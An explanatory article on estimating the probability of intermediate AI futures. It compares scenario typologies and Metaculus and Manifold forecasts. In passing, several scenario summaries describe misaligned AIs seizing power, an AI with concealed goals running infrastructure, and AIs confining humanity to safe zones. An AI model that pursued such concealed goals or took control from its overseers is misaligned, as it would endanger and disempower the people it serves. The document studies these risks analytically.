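# How likely are AI futures that are neither utopian nor catastrophic? Scenario typologies and probability estimates

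## What counts as an intermediate AI future

Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that would match or beat skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, and their effects on people. Public debate focuses on two outcomes. In a catastrophic future, AI kills everyone or permanently takes control away from humanity. In a utopian future, AI brings very rapid and lasting growth in human flourishing. An intermediate future is any outcome of advanced AI that fits neither description. This broad category includes a world much like the present one with better software, a rich world with bitter politics and mass unemployment, and a world that suffers a terrible AI accident and recovers.

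Anyone who wants to put a probability on such futures needs a list of outcomes that is complete and free of overlap. Metaculus, a website where members of the public post forecasts, enforces this in its multiple-choice questions: exactly one option can come true, and a forecaster's numbers must add up to 100%. A list such as "AI causes extinction, several AI powers compete, AI makes everyone rich" would fail on both counts. The last two could happen together, and a world where AI progress stalls has no place on it. With three categories that do cover everything, the sum is simple:

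intermediate share = 100% − catastrophic share − utopian share

The middle therefore has no size of its own. It depends on where the forecaster puts the two boundaries.

### The two boundaries

Existential catastrophe seems a better lower boundary than extinction, the death of all or nearly all humans, because it also covers any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, by the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), explains why many people who study these risks find extinction too narrow a category. A nuclear war could leave a small population living at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning, or a totalitarian regime could use new technology to control the whole world permanently. Both outcomes seem about as bad as extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, adds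 an AI case in which a superintelligent system with the wrong aims disempowers humanity but conserves the species, much as people conserve giant pandas.

Forecasting studies often use a third threshold for catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, because a death toll is easier to check than a loss of prospects.

The choice between these lines can greatly change how many futures count as intermediate. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* considers worlds in which misaligned AIs, meaning AIs that act egregiously against their developers' intentions, seize effectively all power. It estimates that such a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing literal extinction, and that the expected death toll would be around half of the people then alive. These are one analyst's guesses, in notes the analyst calls low-effort. If they are right, humans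 survive without power in the other 75% of takeover worlds, which count as intermediate if the boundary is extinction but catastrophic if it is disempowerment.

Where the line is drawn can also change how far apart two camps appear to be. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, AI sceptics and worried experts differed by roughly 20 percentage points on the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100. For a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, including major falls in population and very low self-reported well-being, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the worried experts 40%. Some of that convergence is due to the longer period rather than the wider definition.

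Writers have given the upper boundary less attention. Greaves discusses the term "existential eucatastrophe" for an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a more concrete case, Common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people are alive at any given time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody, with war gone and nature restored. This is plainly utopian by everyday standards. But on a moral view where value keeps rising with the number of happy lives, a civilisation spread over many galaxies would be worth vastly more, and Common-sense utopia would fall towards the middle of the scale.

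Some philosophers doubt that an intermediate future is likely. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses the name Dichotomy for the view that the future will almost certainly be worth either close to nothing or some very high amount. In support of this view, the philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that any sufficiently good civilisation would improve over time until it approached the best possible course. The essay rejects this argument. A permanent dictator, for example, could run the world well, badly or anywhere in between, and might learn what is morally valuable and not care. The dispute is over the total value of the long-run future, so a person could accept Dichotomy and still expect the year 2060 to look middling to those living in it.

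### One forecaster, six intermediate shares

A hypothetical example shows the effect of the boundaries. A forecaster divides the possible states of the world in 2100 into seven categories and, for simplicity, attributes every disaster on the list to AI.

| State of the world in 2100 | Her probability |
|---|---|
| Extinction | 2% |
| More than 10% die within five years; survivors permanently lose control to AI | 3% |
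| More than 10% die within five years; humanity recovers and keeps control | 4% |
| No such death toll, but humans permanently lose control to AI | 9% |
| Humans keep control; AI's effects are neutral or bad on balance | 22% |
| Humans keep control; AI's effects are good on balance, but not extremely good | 45% |
| Humans keep control; AI's effects are extremely good | 15% |

If only extinction counts as catastrophic, the catastrophic share is 2%. If a 10% death toll also counts, the share rises to 9%, because the second and third rows are added to the first. If the threshold is instead permanent disempowerment, the share is 14%, because this excludes the world that loses many people and recovers but includes the world that loses control without mass death. The utopian share is 60% if "good on balance" is enough and 15% if the outcome must be "extremely good". Her intermediate share is the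 remainder after subtracting the catastrophic and utopian shares.

| Lower boundary | Upper boundary: good on balance | Upper boundary: extremely good |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 38% | 83% |
| 10% death toll | 31% | 76% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 26% | 71% |

Her forecast stays the same, but the intermediate share ranges from 26% to 83% depending on where the boundaries are drawn. Moving the upper boundary changes the share by 45 percentage points, compared with 12 for the lower one, because she puts so much weight on futures that are good but not wonderful. The lower boundary would matter more for a forecaster who expected AI to take over and spare most people.

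### Four things that pass for the middle

People who predict something between doom and utopia may have any of four different ideas in mind.

Slow progress refers to what AI systems can do. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked a panel of experts to choose among descriptions of AI in 2030. The critical essay *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* summarises the slow-progress description as one in which AI is a useful assistant but falls short of transforming society. Slow progress makes both extremes less likely by any given date, which is probably why people associate it with intermediate futures. But it doesn't determine how people use the technology, and a repressive government could do a good deal of harm with systems well below human level.

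The number of competing AI powers, which might be states, companies or the AI systems themselves, concerns who is in charge. *Beyond Existential Risk* treats this division as a reason to expect futures of middling value, since groups with different values may each control part of the resources. Competition can also end very badly. Redwood Research describes AIs that are in an industrial race and unable to coordinate. In that scenario, any system that spared humans would lose a substantial fraction of its resources, so mild goodwill toward humans might not be enough to protect them.

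A partially aligned AI might care about people a little, or pursue most of what its developers intended and get the rest wrong. Caring a little may be enough for humans to survive, since Redwood Research estimates that keeping them alive through an AI-run industrial expansion would probably take well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. But humans could survive and still have no say in anything, so whether this case counts as intermediate depends heavily on where the lower boundary is set.

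Muddling through means responding to problems as they arise, without an overall plan. Governments write rules after accidents, companies patch systems after failures, and welfare programmes expand after layoffs have begun. Muddling through is a process, so it can lead to any of the three outcomes, including a utopian one.

These are separate dimensions, and one world can be intermediate on all four. Progress could be slow, several countries could have comparable systems, the systems could be roughly but unreliably obedient, and legislatures could be running a few years behind. Another world could combine very fast progress with a single dominant developer and still have an intermediate outcome. Adding up separate probabilities for the four would count some worlds several times, so they cannot serve as a list of outcomes as catastrophic, intermediate and utopian can.

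### Means, medians and why subtraction misleads

Published forecasts usually summarise many people's answers in one number. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted from lowest to highest.

The median and mean can differ a lot when a minority gives high numbers. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 1,321 AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Both are correct summaries, but the median is the middle respondent's answer, while the mean also reflects how high the minority's estimates were.

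Medians have an awkward property for anyone interested in the intermediate share, which three more invented forecasters will show.

| | Catastrophic | Intermediate | Utopian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 1% | 89% | 10% | 100% |
| Forecaster B | 5% | 35% | 60% | 100% |
| Forecaster C | 54% | 41% | 5% | 100% |
| Median | 5% | 41% | 10% | 56% |
| Mean | 20% | 55% | 25% | 100% |

Each person's answers add to 100%, but the medians add to only 56%. The middle answer in each column comes from a different person, so the three medians need not add to 100%. If a report published only the catastrophic and utopian medians, subtracting both from 100% would give an intermediate share of 85%, although the median of the actual answers is 41% and the mean is 55%. In this group, as in many real ones, most people give the extremes modest numbers and a few give them large ones. The medians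 don't reflect how large those few answers are, so subtraction wrongly counts the missing probability as intermediate.

Real forecasts also fail to add up. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chances of various disasters. Rose Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, lists one group's median estimates of extinction risk by 2100: 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear weapons, 0.012% from pathogens and 0.0043% from causes outside human activity. These sum to about 0.47%, but the same group's median for extinction from all causes, which the organisers asked about separately, was 1%. Causes missing from the list may explain part of the difference, but even with a complete list, the separate medians would not have to sum to the overall median.

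Means don't have this problem, because if every forecaster's numbers add to 100%, the group's means do too. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) counts this in favour of plain averaging. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes the underlying rule that, for two mutually exclusive outcomes, averaging the probabilities and then adding them gives the same result as adding them and then averaging. But means are sensitive to outliers. Forecaster C alone accounts for 18 of the 20 percentage points in the mean catastrophic share above. Many forecasting studies use medians for that reason, and Metaculus bases its community prediction on a median that gives recent forecasts more weight.

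When there are only two categories, subtracting a group's median for one from 100% gives its median for the other. If the median for catastrophe is 5%, the median for "no catastrophe" is 95%. That 95% includes utopian futures as well as intermediate ones. Separating them properly requires each person's full set of answers, or at least the same people's mean answers to questions covering every category. Subtracting one group median from another gives a rough figure at best.

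### Deadlines, conditions and superforecasters

To be checkable, a forecast needs a defined event and a date by which it must happen, called the forecast's horizon. Tim Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) credits this remedy for vague prophecy to Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting. Headline estimates of p(doom), the probability that AI ends in disaster, often lack one or both. Among Harford's examples, Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic gave an estimate that has both, a chance of more than 10% that AI kills all humans within a decade.

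Many AI forecasts are also conditional, meaning they give the probability of an outcome assuming something else happens first. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with made-up medical numbers, where learning that a person is vaccinated halves the estimated chance of infection, and then learning that the person has been exposed multiplies it by 3.5.

The probability of an intermediate future depends on whether the estimate assumes AGI, because that assumption excludes the worlds where AI stays modest, and nearly all of those are intermediate. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2070, and put the probability of an intermediate future at 50% if it arrives and close to 100% if it doesn't. Her overall probability is then about 70% (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 100%). Both 50% and 70% are correct reports of her view, but the 50%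 figure assumes that AGI arrives by 2070.

The medians Hadshar lists come from superforecasters, people who were among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. They earned that record mainly on short-range questions about geopolitics and economics. Hadshar notes that there is limited evidence that their accuracy carries over to technical subjects such as AI or to forecasts many decades ahead.

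## How scenario exercises classify AI futures

Governments and research groups have published many sets of AI futures since 2023, mostly so that officials can test policies against them. The writers usually start by listing important factors that nobody can predict, such as how fast AI improves or how many companies control it. They give each factor two or more possible outcomes and combine the outcomes in every way. They then discard the combinations that make no sense, pick a few of the rest that differ sharply from one another, and write a short history of each.

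Scenario exercises can combine two uncertainties into a grid of four worlds. The OECD (2024), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, built such a grid by asking whether the global system for governing AI achieves safety and responsibility, and whether it achieves inclusion and access. The worlds range from an ideal one that achieves both pairs of goals to a worst one that achieves neither. In the two "suboptimal" worlds between them, governments pursue one pair at the expense of the other.

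The number of possible worlds grows quickly with the number of uncertainties. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, updates a set of scenarios from 2023. For the earlier set, analysts chose five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Checking every outcome against every other left 13, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For *The future of AI* (2025), researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, began with 25 parameters and kept nine yes-or-no ones, which makes 512 combinations. They eliminated some of these and grouped the rest into about ten archetypes.

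Reasonable people can disagree about which combinations are incoherent and should be discarded. The Centre for Future Generations ruled out an AI arms race between the US and China in a world where AI can't greatly speed up AI research, reasoning that governments wouldn't then treat AI as a national security priority. One of the British scenarios comes fairly close to that combination, with AI progress slowing while the world still splits into American and Chinese spheres and cyberwarfare drives escalation.

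### The main sets and their dividing questions

The broadest classification covers long-run futures in general, not just AI. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) sorts them into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity, which is roughly a future where technology goes on to transform the human condition. *Long-term future*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives short definitions. Extinction means dying out "prematurely" because the universe will eventually become uninhabitable anyway. Recurrent collapse means repeated declines that stop civilisation from passing a certain level, and a plateau means reaching a level of technology beyond which no further advance is feasible. These classes have no deadline, whereas most of the AI scenarios stop around 2030.

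*Five Worlds of AI* (2023), by the theoretical computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, uses a decision tree to sort AI futures into five scenarios. Its format comes from a 1995 paper in which Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds of computational complexity. The first question is whether AI progress stalls. If it does, the result is AI-Fizzle, in which AI improves productivity but disappoints, much as nuclear power did. If it doesn't, the next question is whether civilisation recognisably continues.

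If civilisation as we know it continues, AI brings a change on the scale of the industrial revolution but remains a tool that humans use. The scenario is called Futurama if the change is good on the whole and AI helps to reduce poverty, and AI-Dystopia if AI's main effects are surveillance, job losses and more wealth for a tiny elite. If civilisation as we know it ends, AIs improve themselves without human help and amount to a new species. In Singularia they act as benevolent gods, and in Paperclipalypse they kill everyone through hostility or indifference.

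Impagliazzo's worlds correspond to mutually exclusive mathematical conjectures, so we already live in one of them but don't know which. Aaronson and Barak point out that their own worlds don't correspond to such conjectures. Laws and human decisions help determine which one comes about, and humanity could move from one to another.

The Government Office for Science first divides its scenarios by AI capability in 2030. AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, matches most humans at most cognitive tasks in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in Take-Off. The office then gives each scenario six scores from 1 to 5.

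| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores cover only the range the analysts considered plausible for 2030, so a capability score of 1 still means systems substantially better than those of mid-2026. A high score isn't always desirable, since a 5 for labour displacement means AI is replacing large numbers of workers.

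Living conditions can differ greatly between scenarios with the same level of AI capability. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both score 3 for capability, and in both AI can automate most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, unemployment is stable and wages rise. In Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches recession levels, only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and profits flow overseas, so the UK gets almost none of the growth it expected.

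The Centre for Future Generations organises its five scenarios by whether progress is rapid, driven by AI that does AI research, or gradual, and by whether one dominant actor or many competitors develop the technology. Each scenario has two possible endings. "Plateau", in which AI hits technical limits, leads to "A bright winter", where AI becomes one more everyday tool, or "Decentralised mayhem", where people remove the safeguards from a freely available model and a wave of cyberattacks follows. "Big AI", in which a few companies come to dominate, leads to "The agent economy" or "Silicon blackmail". "Diplomacy", in which a major AI incident slows development, leads to "Licensed utopia" or "Unstable pause". "Arms race" leads to "Multipolar world" or "Hot war", and "Take-off" leads to "The cognitive revolution" or "Loss of control".

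The OECD paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) classifies futures only by how capable AI becomes. In its four scenarios, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If progress stalls, AI in 2030 can do tasks that take a person hours, but with a lot of human help. If it slows, AI can handle well-defined tasks that take hours or days. If it continues, AI can handle many digital jobs that take a month. If it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses humans in cognitive tasks.

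Hobbs and colleagues' evidence runs to October 2025, and the bottom of this range has since risen. The Government Office for Science cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, of the length of software task that leading models complete about half the time. That length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours by February 2026. Progress could still stall before 2030, but it would now stall at a higher level than Hobbs and colleagues described.

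*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, assumes that AGI is possible and transformative, and examines who gains power from it. Its eight scenarios combine two kinds of development, by one leading actor or by several in a tight race, with four outcomes: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries or weakens both, or its development halts. Because of the starting assumption, the only scenarios in which AI stays modest are those where a treaty or a war stops its development.

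### Sorting the scenarios

None of these exercises sorts all its scenarios into catastrophic, intermediate and utopian, so the placements below are judgements. A scenario counts as catastrophic if it involves existential catastrophe, including a lasting loss of control to AI, and as utopian only if its outcome is extremely good. An asterisk marks an intermediate scenario that could become catastrophic if its bad conditions proved permanent or if enough people died.

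| Scenario set | Catastrophic | Intermediate | Utopian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Extinction; Recurrent collapse | Plateau | Posthumanity |
| Aaronson and Barak | Paperclipalypse | AI-Fizzle; Futurama; AI-Dystopia* | Singularia |
| Government Office for Science | None | Slow Burn; Open Frontier; Augmented Growth; Transformation Economy; Take-Off* | None |
| Centre for Future Generations | Loss of control | A bright winter; Decentralised mayhem; The agent economy; Silicon blackmail*; Unstable pause; Multipolar world; Hot war* | Licensed utopia; The cognitive revolution |
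| Pavel and colleagues | The AGI Coup | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads; Cold War 2; The Wild Frontier; The Corked Bottle; The New '90s; Authoritarian Advantage*; Mushroom Cloud Computing* | None |
| Total | 5 | 23 | 4 |

Of the 32 scenarios, 23 fall in the middle. This count excludes the four OECD trajectories because they describe what AI can do but not what happens to people. Adding them to the middle by default would bring the total to 27 of 36.

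Several placements are debatable. Recurrent collapse is in the catastrophic column because it seems to fit the definition of existential disaster that Bostrom uses, which covers more than extinction. Posthumanity is in the utopian column on the assumption that the transformation goes well, and licensed utopia is there because of its name.

Whether the Take-Off scenario counts as catastrophic depends on the date. In 2030, an AI system with concealed goals runs critical infrastructure, but nothing irreversible has happened yet. The Government Office for Science adds that by 2040 such a system could, in the most extreme case, threaten humanity's existence.

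Loss of control is a good test of the lower boundary. Its AIs build a successor that takes over the world, but a few of the AIs retain some empathy for people and set aside safe zones with a combined area the size of North America. The inhabitants are healthy and comfortable but aren't allowed to leave. By 2196 the human population has shrunk to 220 million. If only extinction counts as catastrophic, this scenario becomes intermediate, along with Recurrent collapse and The AGI Coup, and the intermediate total rises to 26. If all six scenarios with an asterisk count as catastrophic instead, the total falls to 17. A lower bar for utopia would remove a few more, including Futurama.

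The utopian column includes Singularia, in which AIs lead humanity to abundance, and The cognitive revolution, in which people enjoy health, leisure and a basic income while AI runs an economy they no longer understand. Someone who regards any lasting loss of control as a catastrophe would move Singularia to the catastrophic column, and perhaps The cognitive revolution too.

### Why the count is not a probability

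The share of scenarios that are intermediate depends on how the writers divided up the possibilities, so 23 out of 32 does not mean a 72% chance of an intermediate future. The share is 25% for Bostrom, 60% for Aaronson and Barak, 70% for the Centre for Future Generations, 88% for RAND and 100% for the British government. If Aaronson and Barak had split Futurama into a European and an Asian version, their set would have had one more intermediate scenario, but an intermediate future would have been no more likely.

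The share of scenarios that are mixed also depends on how many questions are used to divide them. Suppose every question has one good answer and one bad one. Then only one combination of answers is all good and only one is all bad, however many questions there are. With two questions, half of the combinations are mixed. With five, 30 of the 32 are mixed, or 94%, and with nine, 510 of the 512 are. Asking more questions therefore raises the share of mixed scenarios without making a mixed future any more likely.

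The scenarios also lack clear boundaries. A detailed history, with named companies and a particular virus released at a particular airport, has almost no chance of coming true as written. It represents a group of similar futures. To give that group a probability, someone would have to define which futures belong to it and which belong to other scenarios, and most scenario writers don't. The Government Office for Science states that its five scenarios are not mutually exclusive and that the real future will include elements of each. A forecaster therefore can't divide 100% among them in the way Metaculus requires for its multiple-choice questions.

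The scenarios were also chosen for reasons other than likelihood. Pavel and colleagues picked the futures with the greatest impact, including some they considered improbable, because a small chance of an enormous loss can justify preparation. The Centre for Future Generations aimed for about ten archetypes to avoid overwhelming its readers.

### Why most authors give no probabilities

The Government Office for Science treats the likelihood of its scenarios as out of scope. It distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown and calculating probabilities does not resolve the uncertainty. Its scenarios leave out any action by the UK government so that officials can test policies against them. Any probability assigned to them would therefore be conditional on the government doing nothing new, and people rarely want an estimate with that condition.

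Hobbs and colleagues don't assign probabilities because they consider the evidence too weak. They conclude that they can't rule out any of the four trajectories, and the experts they consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict AI progress to 2030. The Centre for Future Generations decided against assigning likelihoods, preferring that policymakers take each path seriously. Aaronson and Barak wanted to make the debate's assumptions explicit and didn't try to assign probabilities, although forecasting sites have since asked their users to do so.

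Leaving out probabilities is reasonable for stress-testing. A city designing flood defences can start working out what a severe flood looks like before anyone agrees how often one will occur. But the frequency matters when the city decides how much to spend. A minister reading about Take-Off has the same problem, because the scenario doesn't indicate whether its probability is closer to 2% or 40%.

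Scenario exercises still contain judgements of likelihood, but without numbers. Discarding a combination as implausible amounts to giving it a very low probability. One of the Centre for Future Generations' main takeaways is that non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely. The British key findings include a forecast that the market for the most advanced AI will probably stay highly concentrated towards 2030, although Open Frontier describes a world where many companies and countries compete. Readers can't easily check or combine such statements, and they may well disagree about what "unlikely" means.

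### The missing mixed cases

Sharply different scenarios are easy to remember and argue about, but most possible futures fall between them. A future with moderately fast progress, mostly obedient AI, and unevenly shared gains may slightly resemble three scenarios without closely matching any. People who know only the scenarios may think that one of them has to happen.

Aaronson and Barak say at the outset that their list of five worlds isn't exhaustive and that they "concentrate on extreme cases". They allow that the future could be a mixture of these worlds or something that none of them describes. In the comments, one reader said the list lacked a world that changes dramatically and quickly, in ways so thoroughly both good and bad that the overall verdict is a matter of opinion. The physicist John Preskill asked where to find the world in which we all become cyborgs. Aaronson replied that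 it was probably part of Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one considers being a cyborg heaven, hell or neither.

That answer shows that the tree has no branch for mixed cases. Its last question is whether the outcome is good, so a future that is good for some people and bad for others has to be classified as one or the other. According to the post, the same future could be Futurama to some people and AI-Dystopia to others. The difference between those two worlds is therefore partly one of values, which no forecast could resolve.

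The more systematic exercises also leave out mixed cases. The Centre for Future Generations excluded worlds where powerful AI models are free to download and no large-scale misuse follows, "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse matters more for policy. It also chose not to make job losses a core parameter, since they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. Pavel and colleagues at RAND interviewed experts who disliked the idea of the United States simply winning or losing and stressed that the effects could be heavily mixed. The team, which said it aimed to explore extreme outcomes, considered a fifth outcome in which America and its rivals both gain relative to the rest of the world, but folded it into the first two because such gains tend to favour one side.

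The only British scenario with a capability score of 5 has a security score of 1, so the set has no scenario in which very fast progress leads to AI that surpasses the experts and stays under control. The analysts do say that more positive futures are possible with the right intervention, and they added Augmented Growth in 2026 to balance risks with opportunities. But the set lacks a utopian scenario because of how they selected the scenarios, so its absence isn't evidence that such a future is improbable.

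The scenarios are meant for testing policies, and wide spacing between them mostly helps with that. A policy that works in both Slow Burn and Take-Off will probably cope with much of what lies between, and five similar worlds would test it less well. The gaps mislead readers only if they take the scenarios to show which futures are likely.

Hobbs and colleagues add two variants to each of the four trajectories, making twelve profiles in total, each with its own scores for nine abilities such as language, creativity and physical manipulation. Progress that slows could bring simple robots, or AI with poor social skills. Progress that continues could produce AI that is highly capable but forgetful, or AI that works only in the digital world. The variants account for uneven progress, which the four trajectories alone do not, though a forgetful AI could still belong to a happy world or a miserable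 one.

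## What open forecasting sites say about complete sets of AI futures

Most public forecasting questions about AI cover a single event, such as extinction or the arrival of AGI, so their forecasts give little information about other outcomes. Aaronson and Barak's five worlds are a rare exception, because users of Metaculus and the play-money betting site Manifold have had to divide 100% among all five. The worlds are Singularia (utopian), Paperclipalypse (catastrophic) and three that count as intermediate: AI-Fizzle (AI disappoints), Futurama (AI is mostly beneficial) and AI-Dystopia (AI is mostly harmful).

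### The Metaculus forecast

Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) resolves in 2050. In July 2025, with 230 forecasters, the community prediction was 11.8% for AI-Fizzle, 27.1% for Futurama, 24.7% for AI-Dystopia, 20% for Singularia and 16.5% for Paperclipalypse. The first three, which are the intermediate outcomes, total 63.6%.

A later Metaculus snapshot, with 245 forecasters, shows only the three leading options: Futurama at 29.9%, AI-Dystopia at 26.3% and Singularia at 18.3%. That leaves 25.5% for the other two. Neither can exceed Singularia's 18.3%, so AI-Fizzle must have had between 7.2% and 18.3%, which puts the intermediate share between 63% and 75%. If AI-Fizzle was still near 12%, the share was about 68%.

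Counting AI-Dystopia as catastrophic cuts the July 2025 intermediate share to 38.9% and raises the catastrophic share to 41.2%. Aaronson and Barak don't say how long this world lasts, and a permanent version would be an existential catastrophe. Forecasters weren't asked how likely a permanent version was, but if they gave it a quarter of their AI-Dystopia probability, the intermediate share would be about 57%.

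The number of options may also have shaped the answers. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* reports that people's probabilities are biased towards an equal split over the events the questioner lists, and suggests that a typical person starts from equal probabilities and then adjusts too little. Betting doesn't necessarily remove this bias, since *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* found clear evidence of it in an experimental prediction market.

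An equal split across the five options would give each 20% and the three intermediate ones 60%, close to the published 63.6%. A crowd with no knowledge of AI could therefore have produced nearly the same total. If Metaculus had offered a single option for everything between extinction and utopia, an equal split would have given it only 33%. But correcting for a bias toward an equal split wouldn't change the estimates much if each published figure were the average of the crowd's real belief and 20%. The real intermediate share would then be 67.2%, and the real chance of Paperclipalypse 13%.

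The median probability of catastrophe was much lower on a separate Metaculus question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*. It was 1%, although a forecaster who gave 16.5% to extinction by 2050 should give at least that much to a population collapse by 2100. The pull towards an equal split can't explain the low median, because it would push answers to a yes-or-no question towards 50%. Only 44 people had answered, and they may not be the same people who produced the 16.5% figure. Their mean was 19.1%, so a minority must have given very high probabilities.

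### Two play-money markets

Manifold's users bet with mana (Ṁ), a currency that Manifold says they cannot convert to cash. Everyone starts with Ṁ1,000 for free. An option's price is meant to be its probability. A share of an option trading at 30% costs Ṁ0.30 and pays Ṁ1 if the option turns out to be right.

Two Manifold markets use the five worlds, and both resolve in 2150. The site's moderators will choose the winner of *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, while the creator of *Which AI future will we get?* will choose its winner. The table orders several snapshots of each market by number of traders, which only grows over time.

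| Forecast | AI-Fizzle | Futurama | AI-Dystopia | Singularia | Paperclipalypse | Intermediate | Intermediate without AI-Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 220 forecasters | 12% | 27.1% | 22.9% | 19.9% | 18.1% | 62% | 39% |
| Metaculus, 230 forecasters | 11.8% | 27.1% | 24.7% | 20% | 16.5% | 64% | 39% |
| Manifold, moderators decide, 73 traders | 10% | 30% | 10% | 43% | 7% | 50% | 40% |
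| Manifold, moderators decide, 77 traders | 10% | 36% | 9% | 38% | 7% | 55% | 46% |
| Manifold, creator decides, 44 traders | 5% | 18% | 31% | 23% | 22% | 54% | 23% |
| Manifold, creator decides, 51 traders | 20% | 22% | 9% | 33% | 16% | 51% | 42% |
| Manifold, creator decides, 55 traders | 0.7% | 38% | 18% | 34% | 9% | 57% | 39% |
| Manifold, creator decides, 69 traders | 6% | 36% | 9% | 19% | 30% | 51% | 42% |

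The intermediate total stays between 50% and 57% in the markets, a little below the Metaculus figure. The individual options are far less stable. In the market whose outcome its creator will decide, Paperclipalypse went from 22% to 16%, then 9%, then 30%. The final 21-point rise coincided with a 15-point fall in Singularia, so most of the movement was between the two extremes.

Very little trading can move these prices. Between the snapshots with 51 and 55 traders, the total amount traded in that market rose by only Ṁ351, yet AI-Fizzle fell from 20% to 0.7% and Futurama rose from 22% to 38%. One new user's free starting balance could have covered all of that trading. A move from 9% to 30% on extinction could likewise reflect a few determined buyers, so it is not good evidence that a crowd changed its mind about AI.

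Traders also use the same label for different futures. One asked whether the "great harm" in AI-Dystopia meant a more addictive TikTok or near-extinction. A reply gave examples ranging from mass unemployment to devastating outbreaks caused by AI-designed bioweapons. Such outbreaks could easily pass the 10% death threshold for catastrophe.

### Why the prices aren't probabilities

In a deep market, someone who thinks a price is wrong can profit by correcting it, but a payout in 2150 leaves almost no incentive to do so. A trader who thinks 30% is much too high for Paperclipalypse can pay Ṁ70 for a bet against it that returns Ṁ100 if humanity survives. That is a gain of 43% over roughly 125 years, or about 0.3% a year, and the same mana could earn more than that in a week on a football match.

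*Problems with Manifold's Loan System* explains the general effect. If a trader believes an outcome has probability *p* and values a future payout at a fraction δ of its face value, a share is worth δ*p* to that trader. At a discount of 5% a year, Ṁ1 in 2150 is worth about Ṁ0.002 today, so even someone certain of Futurama would have no reason to pay 36% for it and wait. Unlikely outcomes tend to be overpriced because few people will tie up mana for years to bet against them.

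Manifold lends mana against open bets to reduce this cost, but the loans help only slightly. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* considers a trader who values mana 1% less for each day of delay. To that trader, a Ṁ100 bet on a fair coin flip that pays out after a week is worth −Ṁ6.8 without loans and −Ṁ6.6 with them. Interest would compensate traders for waiting. Manifold's *New financial system* (2026) introduced 5% annual interest on open positions, but Manifold soon removed it, partly because users were creating fake markets to collect the payments.

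Traders can still hope to sell early at a better price. In the market that moderators will decide, one user asked what the point of betting was, and another answered that the perceived probability might rise. A trader with that motive is forecasting the opinions of later traders, who may be forecasting opinions too.

Extinction creates a further problem, because nobody would be alive to collect. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* illustrates this with a bet that a die will land on four, five or six, where the bet is off if it lands on one. Three of the five rolls that count are winners, so the fair price is 60%, although the true probability is 50%. For any outcome that excludes extinction, the rule is:

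fair price = probability of the outcome ÷ (1 − probability of extinction)

Under this rule, the July 2025 Metaculus forecast of 63.6% for intermediate futures would become a market price of 76% (63.6 ÷ 83.5), Singularia would rise from 20% to 24%, and Paperclipalypse would trade at zero. Traders who shared the Metaculus crowd's beliefs and sought only profit would therefore make intermediate futures look more likely than they believed them to be.

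Paperclipalypse traded at 7% and 30%, so some people must have been buying it for reasons other than a payout, such as to register an opinion. A reader of Kendiukhov's *AI doom markets*, a post about similar bets, described them as polls weighted by mana, or play money. That seems right, and it means the result depends on who has the most mana and cares enough to spend it.

*Futarchy xrisks and near misses* discusses a possible remedy from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people would trade tickets to refuges that might survive a disaster. These tickets could be worth something even if the disaster came. But a bettor who correctly sees a high risk still gains only if the disaster happens, not if it is narrowly avoided.

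### Who decides what happened

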